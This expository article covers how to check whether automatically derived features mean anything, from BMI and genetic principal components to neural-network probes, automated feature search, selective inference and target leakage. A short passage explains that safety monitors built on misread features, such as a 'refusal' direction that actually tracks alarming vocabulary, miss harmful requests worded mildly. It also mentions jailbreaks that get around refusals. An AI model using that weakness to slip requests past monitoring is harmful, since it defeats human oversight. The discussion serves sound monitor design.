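# Checking Whether Automatically Derived Features Mean Anything

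## What a derived feature is and what it means for one to be meaningful

A derived feature is a variable that an automatic procedure computes from raw data and that people then use or interpret as if it meant something. In statistics and machine learning, a feature is one of the quantities that describe each case, such as a column in a table of patients or a number inside a program that classifies images. Raw features are measured, and computers can calculate derived features from them so quickly that there are often thousands, none of which anyone chose for a reason. Someone then has to decide whether a given feature stands for a concept, meaning a category or quantity that people can name and recognise in new cases, or only appears to. This decision matters more as scientists rely on such features for discovery. *Glyph* (2026), for instance, describes a system that learns features from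 clinical text, laboratory results and scans, and links them to later disease.

### A formula, a component and a neuron

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 70 / 3.0625, or about 22.9. A person devised this formula long before computers, but a program can also derive it. Bouadi, Alavi and colleagues (2024), in *A Report on Leveraging Knowlegde Graphs for Interpretable Feature Generation*, use BMI to illustrate the purpose of their feature-building program. In their example, the data include height, weight and age, and the task is to predict heart disease. Dividing weight by the square of height produces a column more useful than either of the original two. They count a feature as interpretable when experts in the field can understand it and connect it with what they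 already know.

A principal component is a weighted sum of a dataset's columns, with weights calculated from the data, and it gives every case a score. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, give the standard definition, in which the first component is the direction of unit length along which the data vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variance at right angles to those before it. Geneticists have interpreted components for decades. In *The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population*, latitude accounted for 54% of the variance in Swedes' scores on the first component of their genetic data, although the procedure had no information about where anyone lived.

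Neural networks produce far more derived features. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. With inputs 0.5 and 1.0, weights 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.3, which is its activation for those inputs.

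A concept may be spread across several neurons, so researchers also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of activations treated as one variable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a toy network of three neurons. If the network's activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) across cats in many contexts, those numbers can serve as weights. A new input with activations (0.6, 0.9, 0.2) then scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.55, while one with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores about 0.12. A probe is a simple classifier built on this principle. It learns weights and a cut-off from inputs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat", then uses them to detect the concept in the activations of new inputs. Researchers can also find candidate directions without labels by training a second network,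 called a sparse autoencoder.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a feature means anything. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature inside a network purely geometrically, as a subspace (a direction is the one-dimensional case). They treat the feature's meaning as an empirical question that needs further evidence.

### Four claims in one sentence

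A researcher who calls some direction "the honesty feature" of a language model is making four claims: that the pattern is real and not a product of chance, that it matches honesty and not a related concept, that it will keep matching in untested texts, and that the model's answers depend on it. In practice, some of these claims can be true while others are false, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

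To show that a pattern is real, one needs data that played no part in building the feature, and one needs to know what the same procedure produces when there is nothing to find. Repetition alone is not enough, because the pattern may be an artefact, meaning that it comes from the method, the search or the sample and is absent from the thing studied. Artefacts of method can repeat very reliably. The best-known case concerns maps of principal components across Europe. As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues read gradients in these maps as traces of ancient population expansions. Novembre and Stephens later showed that similar gradients can arise without any expansion, because genetic similarity fades with distance. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) explain in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial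 Autocorrelation* that when gene frequencies resemble those nearby, the maps show periodic shapes, which a reader can mistake for signs of migration. A second sample of Europeans might well give the same shapes. François and colleagues simulated the spread of farming into Europe and concluded that even real expansions often leave gradients at right angles to the direction of travel, which contradicts the intuitive reading of the maps.

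A feature can be real and still have the wrong name. Supporting a name requires an independent measurement of the concept, on cases where that concept and similar ones give different answers. Body mass index (BMI) is a good example because X-ray scans can measure fat separately from lean tissue. *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults* found that the standard BMI classes put more than a third of an Italian sample in the wrong weight category, judged by body-fat percentage. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Body Mass Index, Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis, and Waist-to-Hip Ratio*, a study from Saudi Arabia, found that the usual obesity cut-off of 30 identified only 28.9% of the people who were obese by body-fat percentage, though it produced no false positives. BMI still ranked people well. In pairs of one person who was obese by that standard and one who was not, the obese person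 had the higher BMI about 89% of the time. With obesity defined by fat mass index (fat mass relative to height) instead, the same cut-off identified 68.5% of obese people. How well BMI measures fatness therefore depends on the cut-off and on the definition of fatness.

Features of neural networks rarely have a scan to check them against, and their names usually come from someone looking at examples. In the image network Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to seemingly unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire re-examined the same pictures and decided that the neuron detects V-shapes (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*). Both descriptions fit the cats and the cars, but other images distinguish between them.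 According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. That favours the newer name, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions in the same article that understanding some of what a neuron does is not the same as understanding all of it.

Language models now write many of these names. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that matches no concept people recognise, for example when words occur together because of vocabulary rather than meaning. A second model, shown the same evidence, may approve the name. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because no one finds a name for it. Radiology reports yielded a broadly usable interpretation for 52.5% of the image features that *Glyph* linked to later disease. For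 many of the rest, radiologists who looked at the scans themselves could identify meanings that the reports hadn't mentioned.

A feature's name may fit in one hospital or one collection of photographs because the feature tracks a spurious correlate, something that accompanies the concept in that data but may not in a new setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image model that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. Noodles counted in favour of "wok", and adding noodles to a corner of the picture fooled the model 45% of the time. More photographs of the same kind would not have exposed this, since woks in photographs do tend to appear with noodles. Exposing it requires data in which the correlate varies, such as data from other places or populations, or pictures altered on purpose. High accuracy is no substitute for such data, because two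 models that predict equally well may be measuring different things, as *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) points out.

Whether the model uses a feature is a causal question. Joshi and colleagues sort the possible evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?), and evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, this shows only that refusal is decodable there, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activations and the refusals change, they have found an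 effect under the conditions they tried, but they have not yet shown that it is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

Even a successful intervention may affect more than the concept a feature is named for. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with known concepts such as sentiment and verb tense. Each feature was typically sensitive to only one concept, but pushing it up or down often changed several. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a feature deserves a concept's name only if it also plays that concept's part in the computation. That seems right when the goal is to control a model through the feature, but for sorting documents, a good match on new documents is enough.

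### Irrelevant in what sense?

"Use" and "importance" have several precise meanings, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a tidy way to keep them apart. They ask what it would mean for the feature *not* to matter. Write Xⱼ for the feature in question, X₋ⱼ for all the other features, Y for the outcome and f for the model's prediction function. Then Xⱼ may be irrelevant in any of these senses:

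- Marginal: I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Taken alone, the feature carries no information about the outcome.
- Conditional: I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) = 0. Once all the other features are known, this one carries no further information about the outcome.
- Functional: f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every input x, for some function g. One can write the model's prediction without mentioning the feature. There is also a pointwise version, ∂f/∂xⱼ = 0, which concerns only tiny changes around one particular input.
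- Risk-based: R₋ⱼ − R = 0. Here R is the lowest average error that any model in a chosen family can reach with all the features, and R₋ⱼ the lowest it can reach without this one.
- Causal: P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) for all values a and b. The "do" marks an intervention. Setting the feature to one value or another leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

The functional version depends only on a model, while the marginal, conditional and causal versions depend only on the world. The risk-based version depends on both, since using a different family of models can change the answer.

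Marginal, conditional and causal relevance can differ even in simple cases. For example, an outcome might be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Either coin alone tells you nothing about the outcome, so each is marginally irrelevant, but once you know one coin, the other determines the outcome. In a chain where X changes M and M changes Y, intervening on X changes Y, so X is causally relevant, but X tells you nothing more about Y once you know M.

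Under the conditional version, BMI is irrelevant to every outcome as long as weight and height both stay in the table, because it is a function of those two columns. It can still be worth computing. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a number X₁ drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, a second column X₂ = X₁², and an outcome equal to X₁². X₂ adds no information to X₁, but a linear model can't square X₁, so it fails with X₁ alone and predicts perfectly once X₂ is included. Derived features often help in this way, by putting existing information into a form that a limited model can use. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a derived feature adds new information.

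### Two copies of one column

In the simplest case, a hospital wants to predict how long patients stay, and its table has two identical columns. One is for blood tests ordered on the first day, and the other, from the billing system, is for blood tests billed on the first day.

| Patient | Tests ordered | Tests billed | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
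| D | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If these four patients are the whole population, each test column has a correlation of 0.99 with length of stay, so neither is marginally irrelevant. But once you know the tests ordered, the tests billed add nothing, and vice versa, so both are conditionally irrelevant. The risk-based answer is the same, because the best straight-line model has a mean squared error of 0.05 with both columns or with only one. Without either column, the best guess is the average stay of four days, with an error of 2.5. A procedure that tests each column by removing only that column would therefore find both worthless, although together they contain all the available information about length of stay.

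What a fitted model does with the columns is partly an accident. All of these give the same predictions for all four patients:

- days = 0.5 + 1.4 × ordered
- days = 0.5 + 1.4 × billed
- days = 0.5 + 0.7 × ordered + 0.7 × billed
- days = 0.5 + 2.4 × ordered − 1.0 × billed

The billing column has no effect in the model that contains only "ordered", while both columns matter in the model with two equal weights. In the last model the billing column has a negative weight, and a careless reader might conclude that billing for more tests sends people home sooner. Nothing in the table favours one formula over another, because their predictions differ only when the two columns differ. If the billing system fails and records 1 test for a patient who had 5, the "ordered" model predicts 7.5 days, the "billed" model 1.9 and the equal-weights model 4.7.

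Suppose that severe illness leads both to more tests and to longer stays. Then ordering an extra test for a patient doesn't change the stay, and both columns are causally irrelevant despite the correlation of 0.99. But the same table could come from a hospital where patients wait in bed for their results, so that extra tests do lengthen the stay. The table doesn't show which kind of hospital it came from, but an experiment that assigned extra tests at random could. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when assignment is random.

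Exact copies of a feature are rare outside constructed examples, but near-copies are common. In the Swedish data, longitude alone accounted for 34% of the variance in the first component, but it accounted for only a further 0.6% when added to a model that already had latitude, because places farther north in Sweden tend to lie farther east. Raskutti and colleagues met the same problem in 461 breast tumours, where they used a model to distinguish two tumour types by 300 molecular measurements. The typical measurement had a correlation of about 0.72 with its closest match among the others. The protein beta-catenin ranked high by a method that tracks how the model's output changes with its input, but a method that looks for information beyond the other features did not pick it out. These results are compatible because the first is about the model's function and the second is about conditional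 relevance.

Something similar may explain an early result on neural networks. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that researchers deleted easily named neurons, such as those that respond to cats, and found that performance hardly changed. This shows that the network could do without those neurons, but they may still have contributed before they were deleted. Deleting one of two copies also changes little if the network can use the other instead.

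### What misreading costs

In science, the usual harm from misreading a feature is a false finding that looks well supported. Studies of children had linked higher BMI to stiffer arteries and thicker artery walls, and researchers explained this as harm from obesity. According to *Adiposity Rebound or Fat-Free Mass Anabolism in Children*, large studies with body scans now suggest that much of the link comes from lean mass rather than fat, and reflects a normal adaptation of the vessels. The correlation was sound, but treating BMI as a measure of fat was a large error, because children in the United Kingdom carry about four times as much lean mass as fat.

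A true explanation can mislead the user who asks for it. A patient who is told that "number of tests" was the most important factor in a predicted hospital stay may refuse tests in order to get home sooner. Raskutti and colleagues note how easily this happens in collaborations. A practitioner may use "important" to mean that changing the variable would change the outcome, while the engineer who built the model may mean only that removing the variable increases the prediction error.

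A safety monitor for an AI system can miss harmful requests if it relies on a feature that has been misinterpreted. Suppose a team finds a direction that predicts refusals on its test prompts and treats it as a measure of whether the model detects danger. If the direction actually tracks alarming vocabulary, it won't activate on a harmful request in mild words, and the team will think the request is safe. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that turned out to activate on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on unrelated text. Lie detectors built from such features generally did no better than simpler methods, according to the same post.

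## Ruling out chance and leakage in features built by automated search

Automated feature engineering means letting a program build new columns for a table and keep those that improve a model's predictions. The program may try thousands of formulas before it returns a handful, and some of these predict well in the available rows only by luck. Others predict well because of target leakage, which means the feature contains information about the answer that wouldn't be available at the time of prediction. Anyone interpreting a formula has to rule out both first, since a pattern that arose by chance has no meaning to find.

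### Expand, then reduce

Most of these programs use a method called expand-and-reduce. They apply operators to the existing columns to create a large pool of candidate features, then discard the ones that don't help. An operator might change a single column, for example by taking its logarithm, or combine two, for example by dividing one by the other. Language models can also propose the formulas, but luck and leakage are just as much of a problem when they do.

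*OpenFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program of this kind that takes only a few minutes on most medium-sized tables. One of its operators averages one column within each category of another, for example to give the mean number of diagnoses in each age group. With m columns and d two-column operators, the number of candidate features grows in proportion to d × m², so a table with hundreds of columns can produce millions of candidates.

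OpenFE trains a model once on the original columns, then trains a small second model on each candidate feature to correct the first model's errors. This is faster than adding each candidate to the table, retraining the model and checking whether the error falls. If yᵢ is the outcome in row i, ŷᵢ the first model's prediction and xᵢ the candidate's value, the second model f′ minimises Σ l(yᵢ, ŷᵢ + f′(xᵢ)), where l measures the error of a single prediction. The candidate's score is the resulting fall in total error, so a candidate that only repeats what the first model already uses gets a low score.

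Even this is too slow for millions of candidates, so OpenFE begins with small samples of the rows. With 950 candidates and 500 rows divided into eight blocks, the first round scores every candidate on one block of 62 rows and keeps the best 475. The next round uses two blocks and keeps 237, the third uses four and keeps 118, and the last uses all eight and keeps 59. OpenFE also removes duplicates and any finalist whose score isn't positive. It then trains one model on the finalists and the original columns, ranks the finalists by their contribution and returns the top few. OpenFE never compares the scores with what noise would produce, so each round keeps the better half even if every candidate is worthless.

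OpenFE does find useful columns. It beat the competing methods on most of ten benchmark tables and reduced the typical error on Californian house prices from 0.432 to 0.421. In a larger trial on 68 tables, however, no method, including OpenFE, produced a significant gain on 19 of them.

*Statistical Test for Auto Feature Engineering by Selective Inference* (Matsukawa, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler algorithm that searches a tree. Each node is a set of columns, and the algorithm makes new nodes by adding a column built with one of a few operations, such as a sine, a square root or a product. It ranks the nodes by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 per column to a measure of how badly a linear model fits, so lower is better. It then builds the next level from the best nodes, down to six levels in the experiments. Later columns can build on earlier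 ones, so the search can produce nested formulas such as sin(exp(x₂)).

### What 950 formulas find in noise

Suppose a table has 500 rows and 20 numeric columns, none of which is related to the outcome. The columns form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each pair gives one sum, one product, one difference (reversing it only changes the sign) and two ratios, which makes 950 candidate features.

At the 5% level, each unrelated candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. An analyst who tests every candidate can therefore expect an average of 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 "significant" formulas from pure noise. This average doesn't depend on whether the candidates resemble each other.

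The best of them will easily pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Over n rows, the correlation between an unrelated column and the outcome varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 here, and the threshold is 1.96 times that, or 0.088. If the candidates are independent, the largest of the 950 correlations has about an even chance of exceeding 3.4 standard deviations, or about 0.15. A correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.0007 when calculated as if it were from the only formula tried.

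Candidates built from the same columns overlap, so the real maximum is somewhat lower. But searches rarely stop after one round. Applying the same four operations to all 970 columns gives 2.35 million further candidates, and the largest chance correlation among them is about 0.23, again assuming independence. Adding rows protects against chance correlations better than shortening the list of formulas does. With 50,000 rows, the largest correlation among 950 noise candidates is only about 0.015.

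The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of candidates. In this example, that raises the threshold from 0.088 to about 0.18. The correction is valid but often too strict, because it counts near-copies as separate attempts. It also requires counting every formula the search *could* have tried, which can be an enormous number if the search adapts as it goes.

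### Fresh rows, shuffled outcomes and decoys

The simplest check is to set some rows aside before the search and test the finished formula on them once. When data are plentiful, *Feature Engineering Without Overfitting*, a textbook section, recommends also keeping a separate set just for discovering features. Testing on only some of the rows lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A formula with a true correlation of 0.15 with the outcome will pass a 5% test in 100 held-out rows only about a third of the time. Holding out 250 of the 500 rows raises this to about two thirds but leaves only 250 for the search.

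A test set also stops giving a fair estimate of performance once people use it to make choices. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 tables using AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Choosing the best of ten models by test score raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.040 over choosing one at random. Roth attributes about 90% of this increase to luck in tables of typical size (about 1,900 rows), but only 8% in tables of 100,000 rows, where the chosen model really was better.

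Cross-validation makes better use of the rows. The analyst divides them into, for example, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. To rule out chance, the analyst must also rerun the search from scratch on each set of four parts. A common mistake is to search all the rows first and cross-validate afterwards. Roth found that selecting columns this way added only 0.001 to AUC in 72 tables with fewer columns than rows. In 49 tables with more than one column for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average, and as much as 0.10 where there were about as many columns as rows. Automated search easily takes a table into that range, since 950 candidates for 500 rows is nearly two per row. Repeating the search requires five searches instead of one, and they may return five different formulas. The score therefore applies to the search procedure rather than to any single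 formula.

Another approach is to find out what the search produces when there is nothing to find. The analyst shuffles the outcome column, which breaks its link with every other column, then repeats the entire search and records the best score. After 99 shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled searches that did at least as well as the real one) / 100. In the 950-candidate example, nine out of ten shuffled searches would have a best correlation between about 0.13 and 0.18. A real result of 0.16 would be unremarkable, while 0.25 would probably beat all 99. Overlap between candidates doesn't matter here, because shuffling leaves it intact. (Researchers use random baselines in a similar way for features of neural networks.)

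Shuffling is also limited because it tests only whether *anything* in the table predicts the outcome. If age alone predicts length of stay, then age divided by shoe size may well score higher than every formula found in the shuffled data, even though shoe size contributes nothing. To find out whether a formula adds anything, the analyst has to compare it with a model that already contains the original columns.

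Knockoffs are synthetic decoy columns that compete with the real ones. The analyst builds each decoy without looking at the outcome, in such a way that swapping any columns with their decoys would leave the joint distribution of the whole set unchanged. A model then gives an importance score to each column and to its decoy, and Wⱼ is the difference between the two for column j. If column j adds nothing to the other columns (conditional irrelevance), Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The negative values therefore show roughly how many of the positive ones are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the analyst selects every column with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

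(1 + number of columns with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of columns with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

With 30 columns above the threshold and 2 below its negative, the ratio is 3/30, or 10%.

Derived features fit badly into this scheme. If a table contains two columns and their sum, the two columns determine the sum exactly, so the only valid decoy for the sum is the sum itself, and its W is always zero. One solution is to make decoys for the original columns only and let the search build formulas from both the columns and their decoys, but the guarantee then applies to the original columns and not the formulas. Small tables are also a problem because, with the 1 in the numerator, meeting a 10% limit requires at least ten selections, which is half of a 20-column table. Making good decoys also requires a good model of how all the columns vary together.

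Finally, the analyst can repeat the search on many random halves of the data and count how often each formula returns. High counts can mislead because the halves come from the same rows and share chance patterns. For example, the noise formula with a correlation of 0.15 in the full 500 rows will still have a correlation of about 0.15, give or take 0.045, in a random half. If each search keeps its ten best candidates out of 950, that formula will return in roughly four out of ten halves, although a given noise formula has only about a 1% chance of making the top ten in new data. A formula's stability should therefore count as evidence only if the formula returns in a large majority of the halves. Real formulas can also fail this test when similar ones, such as weight/height and weight/height², replace each other in the top ten from one half to the next.

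### P-values that allow for the search

Selective inference allows searching and testing on the same rows. An ordinary p-value is the probability that noise would give a result at least this large for a formula chosen in advance. It is not valid after a search, because the formula was selected for its large result. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with hypothetical datasets in which the search would have selected the same formula.

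Suppose a search compares two candidate features with independent z-scores (estimated effect divided by standard error) and keeps the one with the larger absolute value. The winner scores 2.1 and the loser 1.5. The ordinary p-value is P(|Z| ≥ 2.1) = 0.036, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. But the winner had to score beyond 1.5 in either direction to be selected, so its score should be compared with a truncated normal distribution, which here excludes values between −1.5 and 1.5. The corrected p-value is 0.036 / P(|Z| ≥ 1.5) = 0.036 / 0.134 = 0.27. If the loser had scored only 0.3, the corrected p-value would have been 0.047. The same winning score can therefore be weak or fairly good evidence, depending on how close the loser's score was.

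A tree search makes many comparisons, and no single cut-off describes them all. Matsukawa and colleagues work out the truncation as follows. Let y be the list of outcomes, which they treat as an unknown average plus normal noise with known covariance Σ. Once the search has ended, they fit a linear model to the generated features and take the coefficient of the feature under test. That coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, z = ηᵀy, with weights η that depend on which features the search generated. They then write the outcomes as

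y = a + bz, with b = Ση / (ηᵀΣη),

where a is the part of the data that is statistically independent of z. Holding a fixed and varying z gives a line of imaginary datasets that passes through the real one. Some stretches of this line lead the search to the same features, and others don't. Call the matching values 𝒵. If the true coefficient is zero, z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ηᵀΣη, truncated to 𝒵. The corrected p-value is P(|z| ≥ |z observed|, given that z lies in 𝒵).

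The last step is to find 𝒵. The search uses the outcomes only when it compares AIC values, and along the line every AIC value is a quadratic function of z. The result of a comparison can therefore change only at a root of a quadratic equation. Solving these equations gives an interval on which the search must take the same path. The program moves just past the end of that interval, runs the search again, and continues along the line, collecting every interval on which the search selects the same features as it did on the observed data.

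To measure false positives, Matsukawa and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets of pure noise for each setting, with four columns and 100 to 200 rows. The uncorrected test gave false positives more than 5% of the time, the level it was set to allow. The selective test, the Bonferroni correction and data splitting (searching on some of the rows and testing on the rest) all kept the rate within 5%. The Bonferroni correction required an ordinary p-value below about 0.00005 because it had to allow for 1,092 possible search results (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729).

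To measure power, they built outcomes from known formulas, such as exp(x₂) and x₄ × exp(x₂), and counted how often each valid test detected them. The selective test did best at every signal strength, followed by data splitting. On subsamples of eight real datasets, the gap between the two was never more than four percentage points. With 200 rows of data on the heating needs of buildings, for example, the selective test found a significant feature 50% of the time and data splitting 46%. The selective test also lets the search use all the rows, which produces better-fitting formulas. Data splitting is much simpler, though, and gives up little when there are plenty of independent rows.

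Splitting is less safe when neighbouring rows resemble each other, as hourly measurements do. Matsukawa and colleagues found that it still controlled false positives when the noise was correlated from row to row, but Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, found that it did not. This is probably because the columns in their simulations were also correlated from row to row, and alternate rows went to different halves, so a chance pattern in one half tended to recur in the other.

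Selective inference used to require a new derivation for each search algorithm. Katsuoka and colleagues wrote a program that derives 𝒵 automatically for any algorithm built from basic arithmetic and comparisons. They tried it on the lasso, a standard method for choosing columns, with its settings tuned by cross-validation. On data about aerofoil noise, it found a significant column in 84% of subsamples, compared with 65% for the Bonferroni correction. A shortcut that used only the interval around the real data, instead of exploring the whole line, found one in 4%.

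Both versions assume normal noise with a known covariance, though in Matsukawa and colleagues' simulations the false-positive rate remained controlled when they estimated the variance from the data or made the noise mildly non-normal. Computing time is a more serious limit, because in their tests it grew exponentially with the number of rows. The test behind the p-value also checks only whether a feature has a non-zero coefficient in a linear model alongside the other selected features, so a feature that leaks the answer would pass easily.

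### Inflated scores in the research literature

Researchers who develop these programs have made the same mistakes as their users. *IIFE* (Overman, Klabjan and Utke, 2024) introduces a search method and identifies three problems in how earlier papers measured success.

Most papers reported the same cross-validation scores, computed on the full dataset, that had guided the search. To measure how much this matters, Overman and colleagues ran EAAFE, an existing genetic algorithm method, on their benchmark tables with linear models. The new features improved performance by an average of 21.03% in cross-validation but only 15.33% on held-out rows, so the usual way of reporting exaggerated the gain by more than a third.

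OpenFE used a held-out test set, but its grouping operators calculated their averages over the training and test rows together. These averages used the test rows' other columns, but not their outcomes. When Overman and colleagues restricted the averages to training rows, most tables showed no significant change, but the original version had scored 14.01% higher than the corrected one on the aerofoil data and 1.95% higher on a table of board-game positions. Using the test rows in this way is legitimate if all the cases to be predicted are available in advance, as in many online competitions, but not if they arrive one at a time. The largest gain that Zhang and colleagues reported was on a table of diabetic patients' hospital readmissions, where AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.888 while no rival method got above 0.732. Overman and colleagues didn't rerun that table, and a gain that large should be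 checked in the same way.

The third problem is that most papers didn't tune the model's settings both before and after adding features. If the starting model is poorly tuned, any added feature can look valuable. Some gains remained large after all three problems were corrected. On the aerofoil data, Overman and colleagues' own method nearly doubled a linear model's score, from 0.33 to 0.65. But on the credit-card default data, none of the five methods they compared changed the accuracy of logistic regression by more than 0.002.

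### When the answer leaks into the feature

Target encoding is a common way to turn a category, such as a postcode, into a number. It replaces each category with the average outcome of the rows in it, so a postcode where 30% of patients return to hospital becomes 0.30. If the analyst computes these averages before splitting the data, each test row's outcome is included in the average used as its feature.

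This can create impressive results even when there is no real effect. Suppose that readmission is a fair coin toss and that every postcode has exactly two patients in the table. The encoded column is then 0 when neither patient returned, 1 when both did and 0.5 otherwise. Half of the patients have a 0 or a 1, which reveals their outcome, and guessing is right for about half of the rest. The accuracy is therefore 75% and the AUC is 0.875, although nobody can predict the outcome. In general, with k patients per postcode and no real effect, the encoded column has a correlation of 1/√k with the outcome. Even with 44 patients per postcode, the correlation is 0.15, as high as that of the best of 950 noise formulas.

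The remedy is to split the data first and compute the averages from training rows only. Each training row's average should also leave out that row's own outcome, or the model will rely too heavily on the column. Roth tested 1,208 tables with categorical columns and found that computing the averages from the full data raised AUC by 0.021 on average, and raised it at least slightly in 80% of the tables. Replacing categories with arbitrary whole numbers on the full data had almost no effect (0.0006), as did rescaling the columns, so the risk depends mostly on whether a preparatory step uses the outcome.

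Shuffling the outcome exposes a leak of this kind as long as the analyst repeats the encoding after each shuffle, because the score stays high even though there is nothing left to predict. It doesn't expose a leak that was already in the raw columns. Suppose a hospital wants to predict length of stay, and its table contains each patient's total bill for the room and the daily rate. The bill divided by the rate is the length of stay, and a search that tries ratios will find it. The formula will pass every test for chance and return in every resample, but it can't make a prediction on the day of admission because nobody knows the total bill yet. Only someone who knows when each column was recorded can catch this.

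Leakage is common in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes all kinds of leakage, not only features that contain the answer. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the list's compilers suggest that the total is a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

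Reviews on the list found problems at very different rates: 156 of 171 papers on law, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology, and 18 of 122 in neuroimaging. The fault in the clinical epidemiology papers was selecting features on training and test data together. These papers are not a random sample of science, so the reviews don't give an overall rate. Leaks can also change a study's conclusion. Four studies reported that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression does, and one of them used proxies for the outcome as features. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models' advantage essentially disappeared in all four.

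## Checking that people can understand a derived column

A formula can pass every test for chance and leakage and still mean nothing to the people who use it. Short formulas are especially deceptive because they are easy to read. Suppose a search of hospital records finds that age divided by distance from the hospital predicts readmission. A 60-year-old who lives 12 km away scores 60 / 12 = 5, and so does a 20-year-old who lives 4 km away, though the two have nothing obvious in common. If a patient moves from 1 km away to 0.1 km away, the score rises tenfold, but it's hard to think of anything about the patient's health that would rise with it.

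BMI also combines two columns, but people with equal values do have something in common. Someone who is 1.60 m tall and weighs 58.6 kg and someone who is 1.90 m tall and weighs 82.7 kg both have a BMI of 22.9, and both are of medium build for their height. Doctors and many patients know roughly which values are high. BMI may be a poor measure of fat, but people can recognise the concept of "weight for height" in new cases.

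### What "interpretable" leaves out

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that the word "interpretable" covers several properties that a feature can have separately. Their taxonomy includes these:

- Readable: users can tell what the words refer to. A column called "x12" fails.
- Human-worded: the description is the one most natural to users, such as "the child has no siblings" instead of "the child has siblings: FALSE".
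- Understandable: the feature is a real-world quantity that users can reason about. The logarithm of humidity is readable, but may not be understandable.
- Meaningful: users have reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome.
- Abstract concept: experts have combined several columns into an idea they already use. In online courses, for instance, "participation" can combine hours of video watched with homework attempts.
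- Trackable: users can trace the value back to the raw data.
- Simulatable: users can recalculate the value themselves. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could be the slope of a trend or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

Other properties concern the model, such as whether a feature is predictive. Zytek and colleagues illustrate the differences with a model that predicts a car's top speed:

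| Feature | Readable | Understandable | Meaningful | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised horsepower | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Colour is blue" | Yes | No | No | No |
| x12 | No | No | No | Yes |

A person can read the formula "age divided by distance" and work it out by hand, and in the example it is predictive, but it isn't understandable. Whether a column is understandable can also depend on the audience, since a cardiologist can reason about quantities that a patient can't.

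Researchers often skip these distinctions. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, from 19 leading conferences and journals. Of these, 49 claimed to generate such features, but only 18 gave a concrete definition. Some papers counted a feature as interpretable just because a person had chosen or built it. Only one measured interpretability directly with a user study.

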